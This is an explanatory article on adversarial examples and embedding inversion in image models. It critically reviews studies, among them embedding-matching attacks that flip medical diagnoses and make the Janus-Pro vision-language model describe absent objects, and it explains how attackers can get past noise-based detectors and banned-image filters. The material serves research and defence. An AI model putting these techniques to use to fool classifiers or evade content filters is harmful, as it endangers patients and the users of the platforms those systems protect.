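Salman and colleagues plot the loss and the cosine similarity for a typical pair but don't report averages over many pairs, so it's hard to tell how close the matches usually were. The closeness matters because they conclude that any model built on the encoder will give the same output for two pictures with matched embeddings. This is certain when f(x) and f(B) are exactly equal, since h(f(x)) = h(f(B)) for every later stage h, but a later stage that reacts strongly to small differences can still give different outputs when the embeddings are only close.

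### Medical images

In a follow-up from the same research group, *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025) measured how the search affects a classifier. They used clipping to limit how much the search could change each picture. For each test picture, they chose a target picture with a different diagnosis, then counted how often the classifier gave the altered picture the correct label for the original and how often it gave the target's label. The four datasets contain images of retinas (APTOS 2019 and RFMiD 2020), blood cells and skin lesions.

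| Dataset | Budget | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Given the target's label | Mean cosine similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS 2019, five grades of disease | 0.02 | 81.3% | 6.0% | 76.4% | 0.84 |
| RFMiD 2020, normal or diseased | 0.02 | 87.2% | 26.5% | 73.5% | 0.77 |
| bloodMNIST | 0.10 | 91.1% | 17.8% | 85.5% | 0.93 |
| dermaMNIST | 0.10 | 74.3% | 51.5% | 73.5% | 0.87 |

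On the retinal photographs, a budget five times as large changed the results by at most one percentage point, so the budget was not limiting the search. Shams and colleagues write that they matched the embeddings closely in every case and that the classifier's own errors are the main reason some pictures didn't get the target's label.

Their figures support this only in part. With a perfect match, the classifier would treat an altered picture as it treats the target picture. It labels about 87% of RFMiD pictures correctly, so about 87% of the altered pictures should have received the target's correct label, but only 73.5% did. The classifier's errors therefore explain about half of the shortfall from 100%. The average cosine similarity of 0.77 corresponds to an angle of roughly 40 degrees, which suggests that many matches were loose, though still good enough to change most diagnoses.

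In the last two rows, the accuracy afterwards and the share with the target's label add up to 125% for dermaMNIST and just over 103% for bloodMNIST. If the target always has a different label, the total can't exceed 100%, because no picture can receive both labels. Perhaps the experimenters chose the pairs differently for these datasets. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, the retinal results are more dependable.

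The reported image quality implies that a typical pixel changed by less than 1% of the brightness range. Shams and colleagues judged the changes by eye and with similarity scores, and report no test with doctors.

They also propose a defence based on their finding that matched pictures were more sensitive to random noise than natural ones. A hospital could add noise to each picture and flag those whose label changes. They call the method reliable but give no detection rates. It relies on the same premise as the detector by Roth and colleagues, which detected nothing once the attackers averaged their loss over the noise. An attacker who knows about this check could also average over the noise.

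### A vision-language model that describes absent things

In *DeepSeek on a Trip*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) tested how a matched embedding affects a language model that answers questions about pictures. They attacked Janus-Pro 7B, an open model from DeepSeek.

Janus-Pro's encoder produces one embedding for each patch of the picture. The search averaged these embeddings and used Adam to reduce the squared distance between that average and the average for a target picture. It stopped when the squared distance was at most 1.44 and the cosine similarity at least 0.95, or after 10,000 steps. It had no perturbation budget.

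One starting picture showed two aeroplanes in the sky, and its target showed a dog behind a glass door. When asked whether there was a dog in the altered picture, the model answered that there was one at the bottom, looking up towards the plane. Another starting picture showed a cake shaped like a roast turkey, and its target showed grazing cows. The model reported a group of cows on a plate in the altered version.

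These answers mix the two pictures, probably because the search matched only the average of the patch embeddings, while the language model receives each one separately. Many different sets of patch embeddings have the same average, and the sets the search found evidently kept some information about the starting picture.

Islam and colleagues used another language model, LLaMA-3.1 8B, to judge the answers. The table shows the share of answers it marked as hallucinated for general questions such as "What do you see in the image?". The last column shows the structural similarity index (SSIM) between the original and altered pictures; identical pictures have an SSIM of 1.

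| Source of the pictures | Original picture | Altered picture | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, ordinary photographs | 1.0% | 98.0% | 0.88 |
| DALL·E 3, generated pictures | 36.0% | 85.5% | 0.91 |
| SVIT, photographs | 16.1% | 88.3% | 0.88 |

The two columns of percentages are not fully comparable, because the judge applied a stricter rule to the altered pictures. It failed an answer about an original only if the answer contradicted the reference answer or claimed something impossible, but it failed an answer about an altered picture if the answer contained anything from the target picture. The judge may also have counted details that both pictures shared.

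ROUGE-L, a cruder measure of overlap in wording that doesn't depend on the judge, also shows a shift. On COCO, the overlap between the model's answers and the text for the original picture fell from 0.68 to 0.42, while the overlap with the text for the target picture rose from 0.32 to 0.45. On average, the answers resembled the two texts about equally, which fits the mixed examples better than a complete switch to the target picture.

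The alterations were larger than in the medical study. For COCO, the reported image quality corresponds to a typical change of about 2.5% of the brightness range. A faster version of the search, with a learning rate of 0.007, changed pixels by about 8% and reduced the SSIM to 0.72. The altered pictures barely affected Janus-Pro 1B, a smaller model of the same family. The study describes the larger model as more vulnerable in one place and slightly more robust in another. The experiments can't determine which is true, because the experimenters made all the pictures using the larger model and only tested whether they transferred to the smaller one.

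### Noise that a network treats as a photograph

The searches so far began with a recognisable picture and kept it recognisable. A search with the same kind of loss can also start from noise, with no limit on how far the image can change, which the first section called synthesis.

In perception research, metamers are physically different stimuli that a person can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2023). They recorded a network's activations for a natural picture at one stage of processing, then adjusted white noise by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations. The resulting image is called a model metamer of the natural picture.

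Each stage in these networks computes its output only from the stage before it, so matching one stage also matches all the later ones, including the label. The earlier stages can still differ. Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the natural picture. Its activations also had to match the natural picture's far better, by three measures, than the activations of two random pictures match each other.

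They then asked people to sort natural pictures and metamers into 16 categories, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In one experiment, 22 participants saw metamers from five standard image networks, and in another, 21 participants saw metamers from five networks trained on larger datasets.

For all ten networks, people recognised fewer metamers as the matched stage got deeper. Metamers from early stages looked much like the original picture. At the last stages, recognition was close to chance and many metamers looked like noise, although the networks classified them as reliably as natural pictures. The participants' mistakes showed no consistent pattern, so the late metamers apparently didn't resemble some other category either.

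A poor search could also produce metamers that look like noise, so Feather and colleagues checked for that. The metamers' activations usually correlated with those of the natural pictures at close to 1, and small differences in match quality did not predict which metamers people could recognise. Other versions of the optimiser changed the look of the metamers somewhat, but people still couldn't recognise them.

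Four networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did two networks trained to recognise spoken words. In the speech test, 20 listeners had to pick each word from a list of 793. Training networks on adversarial examples made their metamers easier for people to recognise, but metamers from late stages were still harder to recognise than natural images.

In *Depth and Representation in Vision Models*, Badger (2022) ran such a search on ResNet50, starting from noise and lowering the L1 distance to the embedding of a Dalmatian photograph at various layers. He recovered a near-perfect copy of the photograph from a trained network's early layers. When he used the late layers and blurred the picture slightly at each step as a prior, he got a cartoon-like dog with different spots.

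On an untrained network without blurring, each step brought the embeddings closer together but moved the input further from the original photograph. A falling loss therefore doesn't show that the search is recovering the photograph.

### Using unrecognisable images on purpose

A picture that a network can recognise but people can't might protect privacy. A face-login system usually stores something derived from each user's face, and if it stores photographs, a thief who copies the database learns what every user looks like. *Unrecognizable Yet Identifiable* (Zakharov, Kuznetsov and Frontoni, 2024) proposes storing a distorted picture instead, one whose embedding is close to that of the real picture.

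They don't run a separate search for each face. Instead they train a second network, the generator G, which distorts any picture X in a single pass. The weights of the embedding network F stay fixed, and the loss for the generator is

(1 − π) · (−d_img) + π · max(0, d_emb − α)

Here d_img is the difference between the pictures, which training is meant to increase, and d_emb is the squared distance between F(G(X)) and F(X). π sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is zero as long as d_emb stays below the margin α, which was 0.2 for faces. Since the embeddings have length 1, this margin allows any cosine similarity above 0.9 without penalty.

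Zakharov and colleagues tested the method in a mock login system that compared new, undistorted pictures with stored ones. They measured F1, which combines the share of accepted pictures that were genuine with the share of genuine pictures that were accepted. With FaceNet, a face-recognition network, F1 was 93.78% when the stored pictures were real photographs and 95.21% when they were distorted. For handwritten digits, F1 was 97.71% without distortion and 97.46% with it. Distortion therefore had little effect on F1, and the small gain on faces may be due to chance.

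The method's security is much less clear. A thief who has a distorted picture and the weights of the embedding network can compute the picture's embedding and search for a face that produces it, using a prior that favours faces. The thief might not need to recover a face, because the stolen picture already has the right embedding and would pass the comparison if the system accepted it as a login photograph. Zakharov and colleagues say that high security would require far more extensive cryptanalysis, and they leave that to further work.

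### Two different failures

These experiments reveal two failures: oversensitivity, where two inputs that look the same to a person have very different embeddings, and excess invariance, where two inputs that look different to a person have nearly the same embedding.

One search can expose both oversensitivity and excess invariance, as an invented model with two input numbers shows. Its embedding is f(x₁, x₂) = 50x₁, so the inputs A = (0.50, 0.9) and B = (0.53, 0.1) have embeddings 25 and 26.5. Adding 0.03 to A's first number gives (0.53, 0.9), which has exactly B's embedding. The model is oversensitive because this tiny change to A moved the embedding all the way to B's. It is also excessively invariant because it ignores the second number, in which the new input and B differ by 0.8.

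A model can also have one failure without the other. The function (50x₁, 50x₂) is just as sensitive but never gives two different inputs the same output. The function x₁ does not depend on x₂, but a small change to its input causes only a small change in its output.

In trained networks, too, reducing oversensitivity does not necessarily remove excess invariance. Across 26 image networks, Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between resistance to adversarial examples and how well people recognised the metamers. Most of this correlation came from the difference between networks trained on adversarial examples and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. They also found that people recognised the metamers of one modified version of AlexNet much better than those of another that was about equally resistant to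 attack.

Many systems treat nearby embeddings as similar content. Suppose a website stores the embeddings of banned pictures and blocks any upload whose embedding is close to one of them. Because of oversensitivity, somebody can alter a banned picture slightly and get it through, since its embedding may now be far from the original's even though the content is nearly the same. Excess invariance can also give pictures with different content similar embeddings, so the website may block a harmless picture, or even static. A better classifier applied to the same embedding can hardly fix these false matches, because the embedding has lost most of the information that would separate the two pictures. The website would have to look at the pixels again or use a different encoder.

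Using two encoders would probably catch many pictures built for only one of them. Feather and colleagues found that people tended to recognise the same metamers that other networks recognised, so much of the excess invariance is specific to one network. An attacker who has the weights of both encoders can add the two losses, though that search has more conditions to satisfy.

### Do such inputs ever occur by themselves?

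One objection is that such inputs never occur unless someone builds them, and this is largely true. A camera is unlikely to produce a late-stage metamer, and random changes to a photograph move its embedding far less than a search does. Neither failure is a practical problem for someone who uses embeddings to sort their own holiday photographs.

Salman and colleagues answer that even the largest dataset covers the space of possible pictures very sparsely, so good benchmark results don't show how a model behaves elsewhere. They are right, but ordinary users may never encounter the rest of that space. Natural pictures also cover it very sparsely, and a benchmark only has to represent natural pictures.

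The reply is much weaker when someone gains from a false match. People who want to pass a face login or evade a filter have a reason to build such inputs, and the search needs only an encoder's weights and some computing time. Keeping the weights secret should help, given how poorly these pictures transferred to other networks. But the weights of Janus-Pro and ImageBind's encoder are public, so anyone attacking a system built on either one already has access to them.

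The reply also fails when the search has no hostile purpose. Badger wanted to see what a layer retains of a photograph, but his search on the late layers still produced a dog with the wrong spots. Anyone who optimises an input against an embedding is building inputs like this one.

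## Why many different inputs give the same output

The search on the three-input model f(x) = (x₁ + 2x₂, x₂ − x₃) ended at (1, 1.5, 0.5), where the output is exactly (4, 1). If someone had originally obtained (4, 1) by running the model on (4, 0, −1), the search would have reached zero loss without recovering any of the three original values.

### A direction the model ignores

The two inputs differ by a multiple of (−2, 1, 1). Adding this vector to any input changes the first output by −2 + 2·1 = 0 and the second by 1 − 1 = 0. Mathematicians call such a vector a null direction. The preimage of (4, 1) is the whole line

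(1, 1.5, 0.5) + t·(−2, 1, 1)

where t can be any number. The found input has t = 0 and the real one has t = −1.5.

Plain gradient descent never moves along the null direction. Every gradient is a combination of the rows (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, −1), and both rows are perpendicular to (−2, 1, 1). Whatever amount of the null direction the start contains is therefore still there at the end, and the search converges to the point on the line that is nearest to its start:

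| Start | Found input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1.5, 0.5) | (4, 1) |
| (2, 0, 0) | (2.33, 0.83, −0.17) | (4, 1) |
| (0, 0, 6) | (−1, 2.5, 1.5) | (4, 1) |
| (4, −1, 0) | (4, 0, −1) | (4, 1) |

The last search finds the real input, but to choose its starting point on purpose, the searcher would have to know something about the input that can't be learned from the output.

Signed steps can move along the null direction, because a vector of signs is usually not a combination of the rows. In the earlier calculation, for example, the signed step to (0.9, 0.9, −0.9) added −0.3 times the null direction (−2, 1, 1). This drift comes from discarding the sizes of the derivatives, so it brings the search closer to the real input only by luck.

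### The same count for a network

In a deep network, the Jacobian takes the place of the fixed matrix. If a network takes a photograph as 150,528 numbers and returns 1,000 logits, a small change to the photograph must satisfy 1,000 equations to leave every logit unchanged. When the Jacobian has full rank, these equations are independent and leave 150,528 − 1,000 = 149,528 directions free. By the implicit function theorem, the inputs near that photograph with exactly the same logits then form a surface of 149,528 dimensions. For a digit classifier with 784 pixels and ten logits, the surface has 774 dimensions.

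The number changes with the output constraint:

| Output constraint | Independent equations | Dimension of the preimage |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 logits exactly | 1,000 | 149,528 |
| All 1,000 probabilities exactly | 999 | 149,529 |
| All 1,000 logits of ResNet-18 exactly | at most 512 | at least 150,016 |
| Every logit within 0.01 of its target | none | 150,528 |
| A chosen label | none | 150,528 |

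The 1,000 probabilities add up to one, so any 999 of them determine the last. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) points out that ResNet-18, an image classifier, computes its 1,000 logits from only 512 numbers. Its Jacobian therefore can't have full rank, and most lists of 1,000 logits have no input that produces them. The last two constraints are inequalities, so if an input satisfies them strictly, all inputs close enough to it do too. The preimage then has the full dimension of the input space, although a tolerance of 0.01 makes it very thin in up to 1,000 directions.

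Counting equations and unknowns also gives a rough limit on how much a single perturbation can control. Suppose a searcher wants to add one pattern to many photographs and get a chosen list of logits for each. Each photograph adds 1,000 equations, so beyond 150 photographs the equations outnumber the pattern's 150,528 unknowns. Choosing only a label constrains the output much less than choosing every logit, so one pattern might set the labels of many more photographs.

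### What the count leaves open

The set of inputs that produce a given output can have a very high dimension and still be far from a particular image. For example, if a model returns only the average brightness of a photograph, the inputs with an average of 0.5 form a surface of 150,527 dimensions, but reaching it from a black image requires changing the pixels by at least 0.5 (root mean square). Explaining adversarial examples within a small budget therefore also requires explaining why some small changes to the input affect the output so strongly.

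The number of inputs that share an output doesn't determine what those inputs look like. Images with the same average brightness include photographs of dogs, pages of text and static. A classifier that made no mistakes would map just as many inputs to each output, because a person's answer also stays the same when the background or lighting changes. Sharing an output becomes a problem when the network ignores differences that people would use to tell classes apart.

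Even when a model has more outputs than inputs, a search may fail to recover the input from the output. Badger notes that one late layer of ResNet50 returns over 369,000 numbers for a picture made of 268,203, and his search on an untrained network still couldn't recover the picture from them. He attributes this partly to layers that discard information and partly to layers that shrink some directions until they barely affect the output. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, 0.001x₂) shrinks x₂. It never gives two different inputs the same output, but a search that accepts an error of 0.01 in each output can be wrong about x₂ by 10.

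The count helps explain why searches that start from noise so often end in noise. A plain gradient step changes the input along one pattern, the current gradient. After 100 steps, the total change is a combination of at most 100 patterns, and the other 150,428 dimensions of the starting noise are unchanged. Signed steps, Adam and clipping break this rule, but they don't steer the search toward removing noise that has no effect on the network's output.

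### Information the classifier leaves unused

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found a way to produce different inputs with the same output without any search. They built an image classifier that can run backwards. It turns a picture into as many numbers as the picture has pixel values, uses the first 1,000 as logits and ignores the rest when it classifies. If the logits of one picture are combined with the unused numbers of a second and the network is run in reverse, it produces an image with exactly the logits of the first.

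Jacobsen and colleagues could give almost any image content the logits of almost any other image, and on ImageNet the results were visually close to natural photographs. So the inputs that produce a single list of logits include recognisable pictures of other classes. Their classifier's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, between those of two ordinary networks, ResNet-18 (30.4%) and ResNet-50 (24.7%). They saw the same failure when they used gradient descent to match logits on ResNet-152, which, unlike their classifier, can't run backwards, though the match was only approximate.

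"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" attributes much of the problem to cross-entropy. This loss rewards a network for logits that predict the label, so once a few cues do that well enough, training does little to make the logits depend on any others. The network still contained the unused information, since a classifier trained only on the values outside the logits predicted the labels even better than the logits did.

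To test the explanation, they added a single pixel to each training digit, at a position that revealed the class, and removed it for the test. An ordinary ResNet made no errors on the training digits but got 73.8% of the test digits wrong. The reversible network got 57.1% wrong, which fell to 34.7% when they added a term to the loss that penalises class information outside the logits. The loss function is evidently part of the cause, but much of the error remains unexplained. Photographs also rarely contain a cue as reliable as the added pixel.

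A simpler dataset shows that a network can get a high test score without learning the correct boundary. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to distinguish points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3. According to the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, one network trained on a million points made no errors on ten million new ones, although most axes of its boundary were wrong, which implies that misclassified points exist on the spheres. Jacobsen and colleagues cite the same work as showing that networks can ignore up to 60% of the coordinates and still be almost perfect. The length of a random point on a high-dimensional sphere is spread fairly evenly across its coordinates, so fewer than half of them give a good estimate of the radius. Someone who chooses the point deliberately can cause an error by concentrating its length in the coordinates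 the network ignores.

Training a network to withstand small perturbations may make it more likely to give the same output for pictures that show different things. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained this way were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter what a picture shows but not the prediction. A network that learns to ignore every change below a certain size will also ignore small changes that alter what the picture shows.

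### Patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people

Invariance concerns the parts of an input that a search can leave alone. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that when a search does change the output, it often adds real evidence for the target class, in a form people can't see, rather than only quirks of one network.

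"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any number computed from an image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after the worst change within the perturbation budget. Useful features that aren't robust are called non-robust. For example, a faint texture might be more common in photographs of trucks than in photographs of frogs, and training a classifier only for accuracy does not favor the shape of a truck over that texture.

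The main experiment went like this:

1. Take a training image, such as a frog, and choose a target class, such as "truck".
2. Search for a small perturbation that makes a standard classifier answer "truck".
3. Store the altered image, which still looks like a frog, with the label "truck".
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

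Nearly all the labels in the new training set look wrong to a person. If the perturbations contained only quirks of the first classifier, the new network should have learned nothing useful about real trucks.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

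Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The middle row has a possible flaw, because the perturbation might also make the visible shape very slightly more like the target class. Gabriel Goh found that this effect could produce a small part of the accuracy. The last row avoids the problem. If every frog image is labeled "truck", a network that learns from visible shapes will classify real frogs as trucks, which lowers its accuracy. The network in that row still classified 43.7% of images correctly.

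In a second experiment, even closer to the searches in the previous section, Ilyas and colleagues started from an unrelated image for each training image x. They used gradient descent to alter that image until its activations in the last hidden layer of a standard classifier approximated those of x, then gave it x's label. The altered images mostly looked like the ones the search had started from, but a network trained on them classified ordinary test images well. Labels that look wrong to a person can therefore be statistically right, because what the search added correlates with the label in real data.

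Non-robust features don't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing that carries over to real images. Those perturbations also failed to transfer to other models, which fits the idea that shared non-robust features cause transfer. Both experiments start from natural images, so even if a perturbation to one of those images contains a pattern typical of trucks, a patch of static labelled "truck" may not.

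### Features that share directions

Neither experiment shows how a network comes to react to such patterns. One proposed mechanism is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so changing one feature also changes the values read for others.

An invented classifier has five classes, A to E, and a hidden layer of only two numbers. Each class has an arrow of length 1 in the plane, and neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart. The input lists the evidence for each class. The hidden layer multiplies each arrow by the evidence for its class and adds the results, and the score of a class is how far the sum extends along its arrow. One unit of evidence for A therefore adds 1 to A's score and 0.31 to B's and E's, and subtracts 0.81 from C's and D's.

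Suppose the evidence is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. The scores are 0.75 for A and 0.69 for B, so the classifier correctly answers A. Now add 0.1 of evidence for C:

| Class | Evidence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| C | 0 → 0.1 | −0.33 | −0.23 |

The classifier now answers B, although A still has the most evidence and the evidence for B hasn't changed. When the classifier chooses between A and B, a unit of evidence for C counts 1.6 times as much as a unit of evidence for B. A gradient search would find this at once, and the perturbation would seem to make no sense to someone who expected it to add signs of B.

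Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on a task of this kind. The perturbations found by projected gradient descent were almost parallel to those predicted from the arrangement of the arrows (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97). When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the networks learned perpendicular arrows, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. The rate at which adversarial examples transferred between networks ranged from 5%, when each network could learn its own arrangement, to 98%, when correlations in the data forced the networks into the same one.

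*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports a similar relation in 30 small models. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for one clear dip where features pair up in opposite directions. Changing the number of features also changes the test data, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of features per dimension.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the logits of a vision transformer and measured how well the arrangement of the class vectors predicted an attack's effect on the classes not involved in it. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded on the wider network, so something else must explain most of their structure there. Strong weight decay, which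 keeps weights small, had much the same effect as a narrow layer. As it reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't necessary for them.

### How large a class region is

The set of inputs that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence has the same dimension as the input space, because it is defined by an inequality. Researchers who measure its "effective dimension" estimate the number of directions in which it extends far.

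One way to estimate the dimension of a class region uses the fact that flat sets in a space of D dimensions generally meet once their dimensions add up to D. In a room, for example, a line and a plane usually meet, but two lines usually miss each other. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took a CIFAR-10 picture from outside the target class, chose d random patterns, and let the search adjust only how much of each pattern to add. If the search starts to reach the target class reliably at some value of d, the effective dimension of the class region is about 3,072 − d, where 3,072 is the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture.

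For all ten classes of a well-trained network, the estimated dimension of the region was above 3,000. A searcher who varies fewer than 72 random patterns, instead of all 3,072 colour values, can therefore usually make the network assign any chosen class a probability of at least one half. The method doesn't limit how much the input can change, so the result shows how easy the regions are to reach, but not that they are close to the starting input.

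Averaging the predictions of several networks made the regions smaller. For small groups of networks, the number of patterns needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the group, as expected if each network adds its own conditions.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, used samples instead. They started from images of uniform random noise, raised the probability of a class by gradient ascent until it passed a threshold (0.9 on CIFAR-10), and repeated this up to a million times. They then computed the variance of the samples along each principal direction, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and combined these into the participation ratio:

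(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

If three directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 3. If one of the three has ten times the variance of each of the other two, the ratio drops to 1.4.

| Set of images | Colour values | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Class region, standard network | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
| Class region, most robust networks | 3,072 | about 250 |
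| Natural ImageNet images of one class | 150,528 | about 20 |
| Class region, standard ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 |

They also tested CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one embedding space. A sample had to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a description such as "a photo of a bedroom", about twice what natural photographs usually reach with a vague description. The ratio was over 135,000, and replacing the description with a string of random letters gave practically the same ratio. All the samples looked like noise.

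Salvatore and colleagues argue that networks assign exponentially more inputs to a class than people do, and that this causes adversarial examples, since a region that fills nearly all of the input space must pass close to every image. To support this, they calculate the distance from a random image to a randomly placed flat sheet of d dimensions. The expected squared distance is (D − d)/6, where D is the number of colour values in an image. On CIFAR-10, where D is 3,072, this is 509 for a sheet of 20 dimensions and 2 for a sheet of 3,060, compared with 512 between two random images. Real regions are bounded, however, and when they simulated ellipsoids of limited size, the squared distance for the largest was still about 50. That is a typical change of 0.13 per colour value, four times the common limit of 8/255.

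The participation ratio is also less informative than it looks. Uniform noise has nearly the same variance in every direction, so a million noise images would score about 3,063 before any search. The 3,060 measured for a standard network therefore shows mainly that the search hardly had to change the noise, which means that almost every noise image is close to one the network confidently labels "cat" and another it confidently labels "truck". The ratio is much weaker evidence about the shape of the whole region, because a search that stops at its first success never visits most of it.

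The same concern applies to the correlations. Across 18 networks, those with lower participation ratios were harder to attack, and their class regions were further from random images. But a search that travels further also replaces more of the starting noise, which lowers the ratio. All three measurements may therefore reflect one property, the distance to the nearest confident input, in which case none of them explains the others. Training a network specifically to have smaller class regions and then attacking it would test the causal claim, but none of the 18 networks was trained for that purpose.

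In 2022, Fort and colleagues found the opposite relationship for a different kind of robustness. Networks with larger class regions coped better with random noise and with corruptions such as those in a standard benchmark of damaged images. More training data also enlarged the regions, and training on shuffled labels shrank them. The two sets of results are compatible, since they concern different disturbances and use different definitions of dimension, but they show that a smaller region does not always make a better classifier.

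### Enclosing the whole preimage

Samples and random patterns give estimates about the preimage, the set of all inputs that produce a given output. Proving something about every input in that set requires an outer or inner bound. An outer bound is a set that provably contains the whole preimage, so no input outside it produces the output. An inner bound is a set that provably lies inside the preimage, so every input in it produces the output.

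We can work out the preimage by hand for the network f(x) = |x₁ − x₂|, with both inputs between 0 and 1. If the output must be at least 0.8, the preimage consists of two triangles in opposite corners of the square, with a total area of 0.04. The smallest box that contains both is the entire square, which excludes no inputs. Splitting the square by which input is larger, as before, gives a tighter outer bound. Where x₁ is larger, x₁ must be at least 0.8 and x₂ at most 0.2, and the other case is the mirror image. The two boxes have a total area of 0.08, twice that of the preimage. For an inner bound, we can use the two boxes with one input at least 0.9 and the other at most 0.1, which cover half of the preimage.

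Bounds with slanted sides fit better than boxes. The condition x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.8 describes one triangle exactly. A verifier can derive such conditions by replacing each undecided ReLU with straight lines above and below it, then combining those lines with the constraint on the output. If the resulting bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the inputs or the units again and bounds each part separately.

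Both steps become much harder as the number of inputs grows. A box around a corner like the one above has twice the corner's volume with two inputs, and about 3.6 million times its volume with ten. Halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶. Splitting only where the bounds are loose avoids most of that work, but closely describing the preimage of a large image classifier still takes too much. Tight bounds are more realistic for a network with a few inputs, such as a controller that receives a position and a speed, where an engineer may want to know every state that leads to a collision.

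## What makes a found input resemble real data

Most of the images that an ordinary classifier labels "dog" with near certainty don't look like dogs, and a search that starts from noise usually stops at one of them. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed this in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* on two then-standard networks, LeNet for handwritten digits and AlexNet for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. In one experiment, they started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and followed the gradient of a class's probability until AlexNet gave that class a probability of 99.99%. People could not recognise most of the resulting images.

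The rest of the images came from an evolutionary algorithm, which needs only the network's scores. It keeps the highest-scoring image so far for each class, alters one at random, and uses the new version to replace the stored image for any class in which it scores higher. In some runs each pixel could change separately, which produced static. In others, a small formula computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced symmetrical and repeated patterns.

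| Kind of image | Classifier | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | LeNet | 200 | 99.99% |
| Patterns | LeNet | 200 | 99.99% |
| Static | AlexNet | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Patterns | AlexNet | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Evolutionary search produced images of static that the network classified with over 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The search method was probably more responsible for this low number than the network, since gradient ascent found images that AlexNet classified with 99.99% confidence.

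The patterns shared features with their target classes. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. When the experimenters erased some copies of a repeated element, the network's confidence often dropped slightly. A high score requires only features that separate one class from the other 999, so the number and arrangement of parts can be wrong. People who knew the class could often see the connection, but Nguyen and colleagues say nobody would have named the class unprompted.

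Their gradient experiment also suggested the remedy. Penalising large pixel values made the images more recognisable but slightly lowered the model's confidence.

### Priors by hand

Benjamin Badger adds such restrictions one at a time in *Image Generation with Classification Models I*. The network is InceptionV3, an ImageNet classifier with about 27 million weights, and the first loss is

L(x) = |200 − z_t| + 0.001 · Σ |xⱼ|

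where z_t is the logit of the target class. The 200 looks like a target output, but it hardly matters. Below 200, the derivative of the first term with respect to z_t is −1 whether the logit is 5 or 150, so this absolute error simply pushes the logit up at a constant rate. Badger uses a logit because a search on the softmax probability can also succeed by lowering the other 999 logits.

The second term is an L1 penalty, which pulls every pixel towards zero. Its derivative is 0.001 for any positive pixel, so over Badger's 100 steps of size 0.15 it can lower a pixel by at most 0.015, from a starting value of about 0.5, which makes it a very weak prior. Badger meant the penalty to stop the search from raising all the logits at once. An image with small pixel values can still have many high logits, so penalising the pixels is not equivalent to penalising the logits, although Badger argues that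 the fixed weights make it so. Badger dropped the penalty in later runs after finding that it made the images noisier.

With this loss alone, a search for "ant" raised the "ant" logit but scattered muddled features across the picture. Results were better for a few classes, such as "washing machine", where small round shapes like glass doors appeared inside distorted rectangles.

The next prior is smoothness. After each of the first 75 steps, the program blurs the image, replacing each pixel by a weighted average of itself and its eight neighbours. The weights are roughly

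| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

Suppose the search has added a fine checkerboard by raising every second pixel by 0.1 and lowering the rest by 0.1. When the blur is applied at a raised pixel, the centre and four corners together contribute 0.05 and the four sides together contribute −0.05, so a single blur removes the checkerboard. A wide patch that is 0.1 brighter keeps its brightness except at the edge. Changes that neighbouring pixels share can therefore build up from step to step, while blurring removes fine patterns about as fast as the gradient adds them.

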